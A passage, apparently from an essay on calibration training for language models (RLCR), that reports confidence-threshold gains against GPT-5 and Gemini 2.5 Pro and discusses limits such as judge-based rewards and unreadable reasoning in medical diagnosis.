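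This worked to a degree. The evaluation measured how much the ratio of right to wrong material improves, on a logarithmic scale, when users see only material that meets their chosen confidence thresholds. On a hard math test, the gain was 0.806 for whole answers, versus 0.207 for GPT-5, and 0.183 for single claims, versus 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One scale counts answers and the other counts claims, but the smaller gain for claims is what we would expect from such indirect training.

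Career advice and moral dilemmas may have no final answer to check. A developer would have to use a judge's opinion in place of correctness, and a model could then be perfectly calibrated about what the judge will approve. Disagreement about what people want would again affect the reward, and the link between confidence, abstention and careful thought would hold only for the judge's preferences.

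Even where answers can be checked, people may want deliberation for its own sake. A doctor who receives a diagnosis with an accurate 80% confidence still needs to see the reasoning, to notice if the model has overlooked an allergy or misread a scan. RLCR would give full reward to a diagnosis even if nobody could follow the reasoning behind it. Making the reasoning readable is therefore a separate goal, and outcome rewards can't show whether it reduces accuracy.
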